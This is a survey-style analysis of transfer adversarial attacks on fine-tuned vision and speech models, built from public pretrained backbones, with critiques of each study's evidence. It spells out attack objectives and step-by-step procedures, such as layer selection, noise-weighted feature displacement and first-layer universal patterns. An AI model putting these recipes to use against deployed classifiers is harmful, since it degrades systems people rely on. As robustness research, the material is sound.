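The comparison with the query-based attack is very weak evidence. The researchers used the Square attack, which searches randomly for changes that help fool the model, and allowed it 10 queries per image. They call this a strong attack with a sizeable budget, but they write in the same paper that query-based attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries. A limit of 10 queries is realistic where a service blocks repeated submissions, but the result doesn't show how the backbone attack compares with a query-based attack allowed the usual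 number of queries.

The backbone attack also changed the target's output probabilities more than a white-box attack did, so the paper describes it as more disruptive. A larger change in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because a misclassified image counts as one error however confident the model is.

Musso and colleagues independently tested the same attack with a budget of 8/255 and 14 steps. They counted only the images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack. The developer had left each backbone unchanged, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

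| Backbone of the detector | White-box PGD (%) | Backbone attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 50 |
| Swin | 100 | 51 |
| DINOv2 | 62 | 28 |

Half the success of a white-box attack is far from "close", but a detector has only two classes, so it would still guess right about half the time if a perturbation scrambled the features completely. The results for CLIP and Swin look consistent with this. After the attack, the chance that the detector scored a fake image above a real one was 54% for CLIP and 47% for Swin, where guessing gives 50%. With a hundred classes, the same scrambling would cause an error almost every time. The attack may therefore come much closer to white-box success on CIFAR-100 than on fake images, and a two-class test can't show how well it works on tasks with many classes.

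Arakelyan and colleagues used only proxies that shared a backbone with their target, and they report no control with an unrelated model or random noise, so their ranking and plots don't show how much of the success depends on sharing a backbone. Musso and colleagues tested their own attack across backbones. Perturbations made on CLIP or Swin fooled the detector on nearly every image when it used the same backbone, on about 56% when it used the other one, and on 8% to 10% when it used DINOv2. Sharing the backbone clearly helps, but much of the effect between CLIP and Swin does not require it.

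### The backbone's weights against every other detail

Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target. To test this, they fine-tuned two sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, which had been pretrained with a self-supervised method called SwAV. The sets had the same datasets, tuning modes and head depths. They differed only in batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update, so their final weights were different.

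One set of models served as the targets. Attacks using the matching model from the other set simulated an attacker who knows every training detail but not the target's weights, while the backbone attack simulated one who knows only the backbone's weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks using the matching model, with only marginal differences on Pets and Flowers.

This experiment does not support the claim, because both attackers had the backbone. The matching models also started from the SwAV weights, so the "everything but the weights" attacker lacked only the target's fine-tuned weights. A proper test would give that attacker a model trained with the target's recipe but from different pretrained weights. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that someone who already has the backbone gains little by also copying the developer's recipe. At least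 for this backbone, keeping the training details private therefore does little to protect a model from such an attacker.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Arakelyan and colleagues report that full fine-tuning substantially weakens proxy attacks but leaves the backbone attack highly effective. Other experiments gave conflicting results for attacks on the features. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three large pretrained models, each adapted to classify ImageNet once by full fine-tuning and once with low-rank adapters. It used the original public models to create both task-specific and task-agnostic attacks. Full fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of both kinds, but the adapters were not enough to defend against either.

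The adapters in that experiment had rank 8 and changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer, where a transformer combines information from different image patches. They altered the backbone's features, but apparently not enough to affect the transfer much. The experiment tested only one rank and one downstream dataset, so it doesn't show whether larger adapters would offer more protection.

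By contrast, *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a universal perturbation made on a self-supervised backbone remained very effective after full fine-tuning on ten-class datasets. The amount of training might explain the disagreement, since fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's more than a million photographs could change the backbone much more than fine-tuning on ten classes. But the attacks and backbones also differed, and nobody has run the two experiments under the same conditions. The early results of Wang and colleagues agree with the ImageNet experiment: their attack was least effective on the flower classifier, the only one of their four in which they had retrained every layer.

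### Amount of data, learning rate and length of training

If more fine-tuning weakens the attack, more fine-tuning data should too. The most direct test of this was in speech recognition, not vision. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four public speech models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked them with nearly inaudible noise computed using the original public models. The attack raised the fine-tuned models' word error rate from 16.4% on clean recordings to 92.6% on average. This rate can exceed 100%, because a model can add words that nobody spoke.

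The same attacks did more harm to the public models, whose average word error rate across the 12 combinations of model and language rose from 24.5% to about 136%. The attack added about 111 percentage points before fine-tuning and 76 after, so roughly two-thirds of the damage transferred. Nafez and colleagues report that the transfer persisted when they fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. This makes it less likely that transfer depends on tiny datasets like the 74 images that Zhang and colleagues used in one of their pairs. Speech is an easier case for the attacker in one respect, though, because the public and fine-tuned models do the same job and the attacker can use the ordinary transcription loss.

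No published experiment on image classifiers seems to have measured how well adversarial examples from the pretrained model transfer when only the learning rate (the size of each weight update) or only the length of fine-tuning changes. The closest results concern other kinds of attack. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) uses specially made inputs to identify which public model a classifier came from. Retraining more of the network generally made identification less accurate, especially in networks with batch normalisation (layers that rescale the features during training). When retraining the last four or five blocks of layers, the experimenters cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001, and in some networks identification became easier again. They suggest that the lower rate kept the weights closer to the original. The number of retrained blocks changed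 at the same time, so the effect of the learning rate alone is uncertain.

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) varies the learning rate and the number of passes through the data when fine-tuning a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 2,500 clean images removed the trigger's effect faster at a learning rate of 0.05 than at 0.01, but the higher rate could greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. At 0.01 the network stayed accurate, but the trigger often still worked when fine-tuning stopped. The developer cannot see the attack's success rate, and so has no direct way to tell when to stop.

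Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, and these may fade at a different speed from the weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. Still, both results suggest that the deciding factor is how far the weights move. Chin and colleagues likewise found that their adversarial attack succeeded less often the further a fine-tuned model had moved from its pretrained weights. If this distance is the deciding factor, retraining every layer at a very low learning rate could leave a model nearly as exposed as tuning only the head. Developers have a reason to choose such low rates, however. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that, when adversarial examples were used during training, a lower learning rate for the backbone gave better accuracy on clean images.

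## How is an image attacked when the downstream task is unknown?

An attacker who does not know the downstream task can still disrupt the features that any task head relies on. The cosine attack of Arakelyan and colleagues disrupts the backbone's final features. Other attacks change the features in intermediate layers, or the attention patterns that produce them, and some move the features towards a chosen target rather than away from their original values. The choice of attack matters most when the developer has retrained the backbone, because retraining undoes some disruptions more than others.

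### Attacks without the head

*Headless Horseman* (2020) first tests how much an attacker loses by ignoring the head. In its centroid attack, the attacker has labelled images from the target's dataset. They average the features of each class c to get a centroid, μ_c, then use the distance from the altered image to each centroid in place of a class score:

d_c = ‖f(x + δ) − μ_c‖

This score is high for a distant class, whereas an ordinary score is high for a likely one. Lowering the usual loss for the correct class therefore moves the features away from that class's centroid and towards the others.

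The attacker's model and the target were both ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, but from different random seeds. With a budget of 8/255, the centroid attack, which ignores the classification head, cut the target's accuracy to 10.57%, about as low as the 11.01% from PGD on the attacker's whole classifier. At 4/255, PGD did slightly better, cutting accuracy to 35.24% compared with 37.64% for the centroid attack.

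The centroid attack still needs the target's classes. The label-blind attack needs only the public ImageNet model, including its original head:

1. Run the clean image through the public model and rank the 1,000 ImageNet classes by score.
2. Pick a class that is not at the top of the ranking.
3. Run targeted PGD on the public model to push the image towards that class.

The image doesn't have to belong to any ImageNet class. The attack worked better when the public model already gave the chosen class a fairly high score. For a photograph of a snapdragon, a class with a fairly high score is a better choice than "tennis ball".

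To test the attack, the researchers froze a public ResNet and trained a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. (The paper calls the network a ResNet-50 in one place and a ResNet-18 in others.) The classifier got 22.10% of clean images wrong, and 66.19% after 80 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised the error to 44.38%, so noise alone could account for about half of the added errors. The attack clearly does more than noise, but the classifier was already fragile before it was attacked.

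The label-blind attack aims at the pretrained model's own classes, as did the white-box examples that almost never transferred in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but it keeps going for a fixed number of steps. Its better result gives some support to the idea that the earlier perturbations were too small.

### Pulling features towards a chosen picture

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer. Lei and colleagues, who pull an image's features towards those of a threat image x_t, train their generator network G to minimise

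2‖f(x + G(x)) − f(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

The first term matches the features and the second keeps the perturbation faint. A clipping step also keeps every change within the budget.

They tested the attack on ten self-supervised ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10. Each downstream dataset had ten classes, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier put the altered image in the same class as the threat image. Averaged over the backbones, the success rate ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on the datasets. It was lowest when the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 and the target classified the larger photographs of ANIMALS10. In that case, the rates for individual backbones ranged from 21.20% to 98.25%. With the two datasets swapped, the average was 99.43%.

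With ten classes, about 10% of images would match the threat image's class by chance, so these rates are unlikely to be noise. But the backbones were small and trained on only 50,000 images, and a backbone trained on millions may be harder to control with a generator.

### Choosing which layers to attack

*Downstream Transfer Attack* works on vision transformers. A typical one cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 square patches and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds one more, the class token, to represent the whole image. Each layer then updates all 197 tokens.

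The attack compares the clean and altered images token by token. If f_k(x)_t is token t after layer k, the attacker uses PGD to minimise the average similarity

s_k = (1/197) Σ_t cos( f_k(x)_t , f_k(x + δ)_t )

The attacker could instead join all the tokens into one list of 151,296 numbers and compute a single cosine. The paper argues that cosine similarity distinguishes images poorly in so many dimensions. In its tests, averaging over tokens usually worked slightly better.

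The attacker can also choose a layer by comparing how far attacking each one lowers the average similarity, s_k, on the public pretrained model. In tests on models fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, perturbations that lowered s_k further on the pretrained model caused more errors on the fine-tuned one, whichever layer the attacker had chosen.

The best layer depends on the pretraining method. The experiments used three 12-layer models pretrained on ImageNet. For MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, similarity fell furthest in layers 1 to 3. For DINO, which trains one network to match another's output on different views of an image, it fell furthest in layers 7 to 9. For AugReg, which uses ordinary labels, layers 11 and 12 were the most vulnerable. Attacking every layer separately would be slow, so the method takes a shortcut:

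1. Attack the first layer with three large steps. If the similarity falls below 0.25, stop and use this image.
2. Otherwise, start again from the clean image with fresh random noise, and attack all the layers from the fourth to the twelfth together for 20 steps.
3. Find the four layers where the similarity is now lowest.
4. Start again and attack only those four layers.

The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on ten datasets in three ways: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation, and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers. They attacked the resulting 90 classifiers with a budget of 10/255. The table gives the average error rate under attack.

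| Pretraining | Full fine-tuning (%) | Low-rank adaptation (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.77 | 95.57 | 94.90 |
| DINO | 88.13 | 94.32 | 95.90 |
| AugReg | 96.44 | 95.78 | 95.15 |
| Average | 93.11 | 95.22 | 95.32 |

### What lies behind the 93%

The paper calls these error rates success rates, although they include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. This inflates the rate a lot for some datasets. The MAE model fully fine-tuned to recognise aircraft got only 48.24% of clean images right, so more than half of the attack's 99.07% success rate came from images the model already got wrong. On average, though, the fully fine-tuned models got only about 14% of clean images wrong. If those images stayed wrong under attack, the attack still succeeded on about 92% of the rest.

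Random guessing on these ten datasets would be wrong about 96% of the time, so an average error of 93% means the attack left most of the classifiers little better than guessing.

The experiment includes neither random noise nor an independently trained model, but some of its other results make noise an unlikely explanation. The fully fine-tuned DINO model misclassified only 4.17% of STL10 images under a universal perturbation with the same budget, compared with 0.91% of clean images. A classifier that failed on any altered image would have done much worse.

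The researchers conclude that adapters leave a model more vulnerable to the attack than full fine-tuning does. The averages support this only weakly, since nearly all the difference comes from DINO. The gap is clearest on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the attack caused 37.09% error after full fine-tuning of DINO, 78.00% with low-rank adaptation and 90.28% with AdaptFormer. For AugReg, the averages are in the reverse order, but all three are so close to the error rate of random guessing that the differences mean little.

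These results conflict with *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, where fully fine-tuned models kept 84% to 92% accuracy under attack and models with low-rank adapters only 10% to 16%. That attack lowers the cosine similarity of the backbone's final features after subtracting their average over a set of training images. (In some backbones the features are not centred on zero, so the cosine means little without this step.)

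The size of the perturbations may be part of the explanation. The task-agnostic attack adjusts each perturbation to a fixed image quality of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 out of 255 per pixel value. *Downstream Transfer Attack* allows changes of up to 10, and large steps probably push many values to that limit, so its perturbations could be up to four times as strong.

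The choice of layer probably matters too. *Downstream Transfer Attack* compares its new attack, which can stop at the first layer, with an older one that raises the distance between clean and altered features at layer 8. Both use a budget of 10/255. On the MAE model fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the older attack caused 33.14% error and the newer one 89.92%. With AdaptFormer in place of full fine-tuning, the older attack caused 77.39%. Full fine-tuning seems to have protected this model much better when the attack disturbed deep features rather than early ones. It may weaken the task-agnostic attack for the same reason, since that attack always disturbs the final features. However, the older and newer attacks also use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer.

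The new attack has weaker results elsewhere:

- On four datasets, its average error fell from 93.07% for a small transformer to 75.25% for a large one. The same comparison gives 88.25% for the medium-sized model, but the main results for what should be the same model average about 95%.
- When the developer started from a backbone that had seen adversarial examples in pretraining, error stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with low-rank adaptation.
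- On an object detector, it lowered mean average precision only from 51.5 to 35.6, although the researchers perturbed just one corner of each image.

### Allowing for fine-tuning with noise

An attacker who changes the public backbone's features as much as possible may move the image in the wrong direction for the fine-tuned backbone. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives an expression for this error and proposes a way to reduce it.

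SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a public model that outlines objects in an image. A large image encoder turns the image into features, and a small decoder turns the features into outlines, guided by a prompt such as a point on the object. Developers usually adapt the encoder and train a new decoder for their own task, so the attacker and the developer have the encoder in common.

Treat the encoder as a chain of m modules. For each module i, let J_i be its derivative, a table of the rates at which its outputs change as its inputs change. Let L be the distance between the clean and altered features at the end of the chain. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker follows is

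∇L · J_m ⋯ J₂ J₁

Fine-tuning adds an unknown change H_i to each derivative. The gradient that the attacker ought to follow is therefore

∇L · (J_m + H_m) ⋯ (J₂ + H₂)(J₁ + H₁)

The difference between the two is the deviation. For an encoder with two modules, multiplying out the brackets gives

∇L · (J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁)

With twelve modules there are 4,095 such terms. Even small changes to the modules can therefore add up.

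Xia and colleagues call the deviation "great", but the formula doesn't give its size, which depends on the H_i. An attack that uses the sign of each gradient entry is affected mainly by changes in the gradient's direction. If fine-tuning doubled every derivative, the gradient would be longer but the attack would take the same steps. The formula also evaluates both products at the fine-tuned model's intermediate features. The attacker has to use the public model's features, which adds another error that the formula leaves out.

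The attacker cannot compute H_i, so the method replaces it with random noise, ε_i J_i, where ε_i comes from a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying out the brackets again and keeping only the terms with a single ε_i leads, after some simplification, to a new quantity to maximise:

‖ D_m + (1/(m − 1)) Σ ε_i · D_i ‖

Here D_i is the feature displacement after the first i modules, and the sum runs from 1 to m − 1. Ordinary feature attacks maximise only ‖D_m‖. The new version adds the displacement after every earlier module, multiplied by random noise.

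The noise may help for a simpler reason than the derivation suggests: on average, it makes the attack favor perturbations that disturb every layer. If the noise has zero mean and the attacker uses the squared length of the vector, the expected value of the new quantity is ‖D_m‖² plus a fixed multiple of the sum of all the earlier ‖D_i‖². This effect doesn't require the noise to resemble the weight changes from fine-tuning. Gaussian noise would be a poor model of those changes for low-rank adapters, which can change the weights only in a very restricted form.

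The full attack also starts from a universal perturbation prepared in advance, instead of from the clean image. Xia and colleagues tested both components, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, on three public adaptations of SAM: one that finds organs in CT scans, one for shadows, and one for camouflaged objects. In the table, a stronger attack gives lower CT and camouflage scores, which measure accuracy out of 100, and a higher error rate for shadows.

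| Attack | CT scans (overlap score) | Shadows (error rate) | Camouflage (structure score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 88.3 |
| Final displacement only | 40.83 | 4.31 | 37.2 |
| With universal start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 36.1 |
| With noise | 6.34 | 8.07 | 36.9 |
| With both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 36.0 |

The noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CT scans. It makes almost no difference on camouflaged objects, where the simple attack is already strong. Those objects appear in ordinary photographs like the ones SAM learned from, so this result fits the idea that the deviation grows when the downstream task is further from the original one. On CT scans, the noise also reportedly increased the cosine similarity between perturbations made on the public model and on the fine-tuned model. It adds little running time, since the full attack took 0.36 seconds per image compared with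 0.32 for the simple version.

They did not compare the noise with a plain sum of the displacements at all layers, so it isn't clear that randomness is necessary. The full attack also transferred better than the simple one between separately trained sizes of SAM, for two of the three sizes used as the source. This suggests its benefits are not specific to fine-tuning.

All three encoders were fine-tuned with only low-rank or other small adapters. The proposition covers any change to the weights, but the experiments don't show whether the attack would still work after full fine-tuning of the encoder, where the deviation should matter most.

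### Several tasks at once

Developers use the same backbones for outlining objects, writing captions and estimating depth, so one altered image could disrupt several systems. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* compared attacks on a backbone's features with attacks on a particular task's head. The researchers froze a small DINOv2 backbone and trained separate heads for classification and segmentation. An attack on the segmentation head lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. An attack on the patch tokens at the end of the backbone lowered segmentation to 11.6 and classification to 0.1%, without using either head.

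Attacking only the class token was less effective on both tasks, leaving scores of 19.2 on segmentation and 7.9% on classification. The patch tokens are apparently the better target, even for classification, which only requires identifying what an image contains.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, disturb the process that combines the tokens. In each attention layer, a transformer calculates how much each token should draw on every other token. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The results form a matrix A for each head, where A_rc is the weight that token r gives to token c. The attack takes the matrices from the last layer and minimises

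Σ_heads average over r, c of A_rc(clean) · A_rc(altered)

The weights in each row are non-negative and add up to 1. The product is small when the altered image has low weights where the clean image had high ones, so minimising it moves attention to parts of the image that previously received little. The attack leaves the class token out of this calculation.

A second term pushes the final features away from their clean values, and the full attack combines the two over 250 steps. (As printed, the combined formula would pull the features back towards their clean values, so it is probably missing a minus sign.)

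| Task | Budget | Measure | Clean | Attention only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ViT-B/16) | 2/255 | attack success | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Captioning (BLIP-2) | 8/255 | similarity to human captions | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation (DINOv2, small) | 8/255 | overlap score, 0 to 1 | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Depth (DINOv2, small) | 8/255 | error | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

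Silva and colleagues conclude that it is better to attack attention for tasks that depend on fine spatial detail, and the final features for tasks that depend on the general content of the image. The evidence is mixed. Attacking attention works clearly better on captioning, and attacking the features works clearly better on classification, but the differences in depth error are small, and both attacks make the segmentation output useless. A task-specific attack raised the depth error to 2.60, so knowing the task still helped for depth estimation.

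In these tests, Silva and colleagues attacked public backbones directly and fine-tuned none of them, but they did test whether the perturbations transferred to unrelated models. When CLIP was used to match photographs with captions, the full attack stopped the correct caption from ranking first for 99.14% of images in one dataset. The same kind of attack, made on CLIP, succeeded only 2.40% of the time on ALBEF, another image-and-text model, and 6.39% on a version of CLIP with a different architecture. In this case the attack depended almost entirely on having the target's own backbone, which suggests that a fine-tuned backbone could also resist it if it had moved far enough from the original.

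### Comparing the attacks

The table covers the attacks that aim for any wrong answer without knowing the task.

| Source | What the attack disturbs | Budget | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Headless Horseman* | score of a plausible ImageNet class | 8/255 | unchanged backbone, CIFAR-10 head | error rises from 22% to 66% |
| *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* | final tokens | 8/255, with typical change near 2.5/255 | three fine-tuned transformers | 10–16% accuracy left with adapters, 84–92% after full fine-tuning |
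| *Downstream Transfer Attack* | tokens at the most vulnerable layers | 10/255 | 90 fine-tuned transformers | 93–95% average error |
| Xia and colleagues | final features, plus earlier ones with noise | 10/255 | three adapted versions of SAM | CT overlap falls from 81.9 to 5.2 |
| Silva and colleagues | last-layer attention and final features | 2/255 or 8/255 | unchanged public backbones | 97–98% success in classification at 2/255 |

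These results can't be used to rank the attacks. An error rate of 66% on ten classes is further from random guessing than 93% on datasets that mostly have dozens or hundreds of classes, and neither can be converted into an overlap score on CT scans. The targets differ even more. A high success rate on an unchanged backbone, even with a budget of 2/255, doesn't show that the attack would work after fine-tuning. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the attacks are tested on the same models with the same budget, but even these can favour the new method. *Downstream Transfer Attack*, for example, compares perturbations tailored to each image with a universal one, which has to work on every image.

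## Can one perturbation work on many images and many fine-tuned models?

A single pattern computed on a pretrained model can fool many of its fine-tuned versions on most images, but its success varies widely with the pretrained model and the task. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) made one pattern for each of three pretrained models. The patterns raised the average error over ten tasks from about 13% to between 72% and 95%. A single pattern is much less reliable at forcing a particular wrong answer.

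A universal perturbation is a stricter test of shared weakness than an attack that adjusts each image separately. Let S(x, δ) be 1 if the perturbation δ fools the model on image x, and 0 if not. An attacker who adjusts each image can achieve at best

average over x of [ max over δ of S(x, δ) ]

An attacker with a single pattern can achieve at best

max over δ of [ average over x of S(x, δ) ]

A single pattern can never do better than perturbations chosen separately for each image, because an attacker choosing separately could always use that same pattern. Here the attacker must also choose the pattern before the fine-tuned model exists, so it has to work on images, tasks and weights the attacker has never seen. A pattern that works under these conditions can't depend on details specific to one image or one head.

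### Raising activations in the first layer

Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changed the weights of early layers least, so they aimed their pattern at those layers. Most feature attacks push features away from their clean values. This one makes them as large as possible, whatever they were before:

maximise the average over x of ‖f_k(x + δ)‖² subject to |δⱼ| ≤ 0.05 for every pixel value j

Here f_k(x) stands for the features after layer k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of their squares. The default is k = 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the budget is about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker updates the shared δ after each batch of 16 ImageNet photographs, for up to 60,000 steps.

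The arithmetic of a convolutional layer helps explain why one pattern can work on many images. The layer starts with a linear step, so for an altered image it computes

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

where W holds the layer's weights. The second term is the same for every image, and if it is large enough it drowns out the first. Ban and Dong's pictures of the features for a photograph of a car fit this account. The pattern raises activations across the whole image and hides the response to details such as tyres and lamps, even after fine-tuning.

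They also measured how similar the best change to δ is across images, using the average cosine similarity between the images' gradients. On a ResNet-101 this was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Ban and Dong's conclusion that high similarity guarantees transfer is too strong. On their vision transformer the similarity was only 0.14, yet the first-layer attack was more successful than on the ResNet-101. Among the older attacks on the ResNet-101, the one with the lowest similarity transferred best. Their proof covers a single layer with random weights, and shows only that updating δ between images does not reduce the similarity.

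Two variants strengthen the attack. One raises activations in the first two layers together. The other trains the pattern on images of Gaussian noise as well as photographs, to keep it from fitting ImageNet's typical brightness and contrast too closely. The noise has an average brightness drawn from 0.4 to 0.6 and a standard deviation drawn from 0.05 to 0.1. On the ResNet-101, training on noise images alone was only about 1.5 points worse than the best mixture of noise and photographs, so an attacker may need few or no photographs.

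### Results on ten tasks

The main experiments used a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50, both pretrained with the self-supervised method SimCLRv2, and a vision transformer pretrained with MAE. Ban and Dong fine-tuned each model on ten datasets: cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds, house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. They compared their attack with eight older attacks, counting variants. The table gives average error rates in per cent.

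| Images | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Every pixel value raised by 0.05 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 43.9 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Best older attack | 59.3 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| First-layer attack | 66.9 | 71.2 | 94.0 |
| First two layers | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.4 |
| First layer, with noise images | 72.2 | 77.8 | 95.3 |

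These rates count an image as a success even if the classifier already got it wrong without the perturbation. If the classifiers still got those images wrong with the perturbation, the strongest version fooled the three groups of classifiers on about 68%, 74% and 95% of the images they had originally got right.

Raising every pixel value equally made almost no difference, but that only brightens the image, and random noise would have been a better control. Two of the older attacks serve as a partial substitute. With the same perturbation budget, they left the transformer's average error at 23% and 27%, so not every pattern made its classifiers fail. Ban and Dong did not test independently trained models.

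Error rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the ResNet-101, the version with noise images caused more than 94% error on cars and pets but only 11.4% on SVHN and 14.6% on CIFAR10. On the ResNet-50, it caused 95.3% error on SVHN. The same method can therefore have little effect on a task with one pretrained model and cause almost total error with another.

The transformer's error rates on CIFAR10 and STL10 were about 99%, which is strange because a classifier that gave every image the same answer would be wrong only 90% of the time on these ten-class datasets. The model can't have simply collapsed into predicting one class, and the paper doesn't explain what happened instead.

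Ban and Dong saved each pattern at four points during its optimisation and reported the best result. An attacker who cannot test the fine-tuned model would not know which saved version works best, so the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. The older attacks presumably had the same advantage.

The attack also caused 59.7% error on a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo, another self-supervised method, compared with 54.3% for the best older attack. On CLIP the figures were 93.6% and 89.1%, but these are weak evidence because the classifiers may have been failing even without an attack. The paper doesn't report their clean accuracy, every attack produced at least 98% error on birds, and eight attacks produced exactly 80.41% error on CIFAR100.

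The evidence beyond classification is weaker. A segmentation model scored between 39.4 and 42.7 under the various attacks, with the lowest score under the new attack. Without a score on unperturbed images for comparison, it isn't clear that any of the attacks did much harm.

Few experiments vary only the length of fine-tuning, but one did. After five passes through STL10, a model classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of altered ones correctly. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen by 1.63 points on clean images but fallen to 28.96% on altered ones. This result comes from a single training run, but it is a reason not to rely on longer fine-tuning as protection against the attack.

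### Early layers or late ones?

Ban and Dong divided each network into five blocks and attacked each block in turn. Attacking an earlier block worked better on the ten downstream tasks, but attacking the middle blocks worked best on ImageNet itself.

Success on the public model is therefore a poor guide for an attacker choosing a perturbation. On the ResNet-101, the universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caused 88.1% error on ImageNet but only 43.9% on the downstream tasks. The first-layer attack caused 37.4% on ImageNet and 66.9% downstream. A perturbation can thus work on many images without working on many fine-tuned models, as the older attack did.

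Adding later layers to the objective didn't help on average. On the ResNet-50, attacking the first two blocks gave an average error of 72.6%. Including the other three blocks with equal weight lowered it to 71.7%, and giving them a hundred times the weight lowered it to 62.4%. On CIFAR10, however, error rose from 64.4% with the early blocks alone to 87.0% with the heaviest weight on the later ones.

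The preference for early layers may also not hold for every transformer. The layer comparison included only one transformer, an MAE model, and *Downstream Transfer Attack* found that the early layers were the weakest only in MAE. The shared weakness is probably not in the same layers in every model, although the early layers are a good first guess for ResNets and MAE.

### A generator that makes one pattern

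*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a generator network to produce the universal pattern. The generator's input is a fixed list of random numbers, so once trained it always produces the same pattern. Training pursues three aims:

- move the altered images' final features away from those of the clean images
- change the images' high-frequency content, meaning fine texture and sharp edges
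- keep the pattern faint

The argument for the second aim is that pushing features without labels may only move an image around within its own class, while a change of texture is more likely to move it out. If H is the filter that extracts high-frequency content, and H is linear, then

H(x + δ) − H(x) = H(δ)

The photograph drops out, so this part of the training simply rewards fine detail in the pattern.

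The main tests trained only a linear head on an unchanged backbone. They covered fourteen pretraining methods, each used on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with four downstream datasets and two sets of images for the attacker. With a budget of 10/255, the pattern succeeded about 76% of the time on average, while a visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded about 91% of the time. The patch also severely degraded image retrieval, the task of finding similar pictures in a collection. On traffic signs, it cut retrieval precision from 84–94% to 10–14%.

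The paper does not state whether images the classifier already got wrong without the perturbation count as successes. They probably don't, because one older attack in its comparison has a success rate of 6.76% against a classifier that got about 37% of clean images wrong.

The attacker is supposed to know neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data, but in half of the settings the attacker's images came from the backbone's pretraining dataset. A fairer test uses three different datasets, with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, an attacker using CIFAR10 images, and STL10 or traffic signs as the downstream task. In that test, the pattern's average success rate was 57% on STL10 and 72% on traffic signs.

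On STL10, the paper also compared AdvEncoder with Ban and Dong's attack, using six ImageNet backbones. AdvEncoder averaged 56%, while the three versions of Ban and Dong's attack averaged between 32% and 42%. The attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which Ban and Dong had beaten easily, did better than all three versions, at 46%.

The unchanged backbone may explain the reversal. Targeting early layers helps when fine-tuning will change the later ones, but that advantage disappears if the developer leaves the backbone unchanged. The images were also much smaller, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the attacker had different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

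*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* tested both attacks on models with backbones fine-tuned using a defence. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR10, average accuracy was 75.0% under Ban and Dong's attack and 78.4% under AdvEncoder, so Ban and Dong's attack was slightly stronger. This fits the explanation, but the defence may have affected the two attacks differently.

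### Choosing an answer without knowing the classes

Lei and colleagues published their targeted attack in May 2026. Its target is a threat image, so the attacker needs no label. To score the attack, the researchers first give the threat image to the finished downstream classifier and note its answer, y_t. The targeted fooling rate is then

number of altered images classified as y_t / number of altered images

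The answer y_t is the classifier's own prediction and may be wrong. If the classifier labels a picture of a horse as a dog, an altered image counts as a success when the classifier also labels it as a dog.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a targeted attack. If a model assigned every image in a balanced ten-class test set to the target class, about 10% would still count as correct because they actually belong to that class.

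An attack can also cause many errors without reliably making the classifier choose the attacker's target class. Lei and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR10 images and used it to attack an animal classifier built on a public MoCo v2+ backbone. The classifier got about 86% of the altered images wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack, but put only 27% in the target class.

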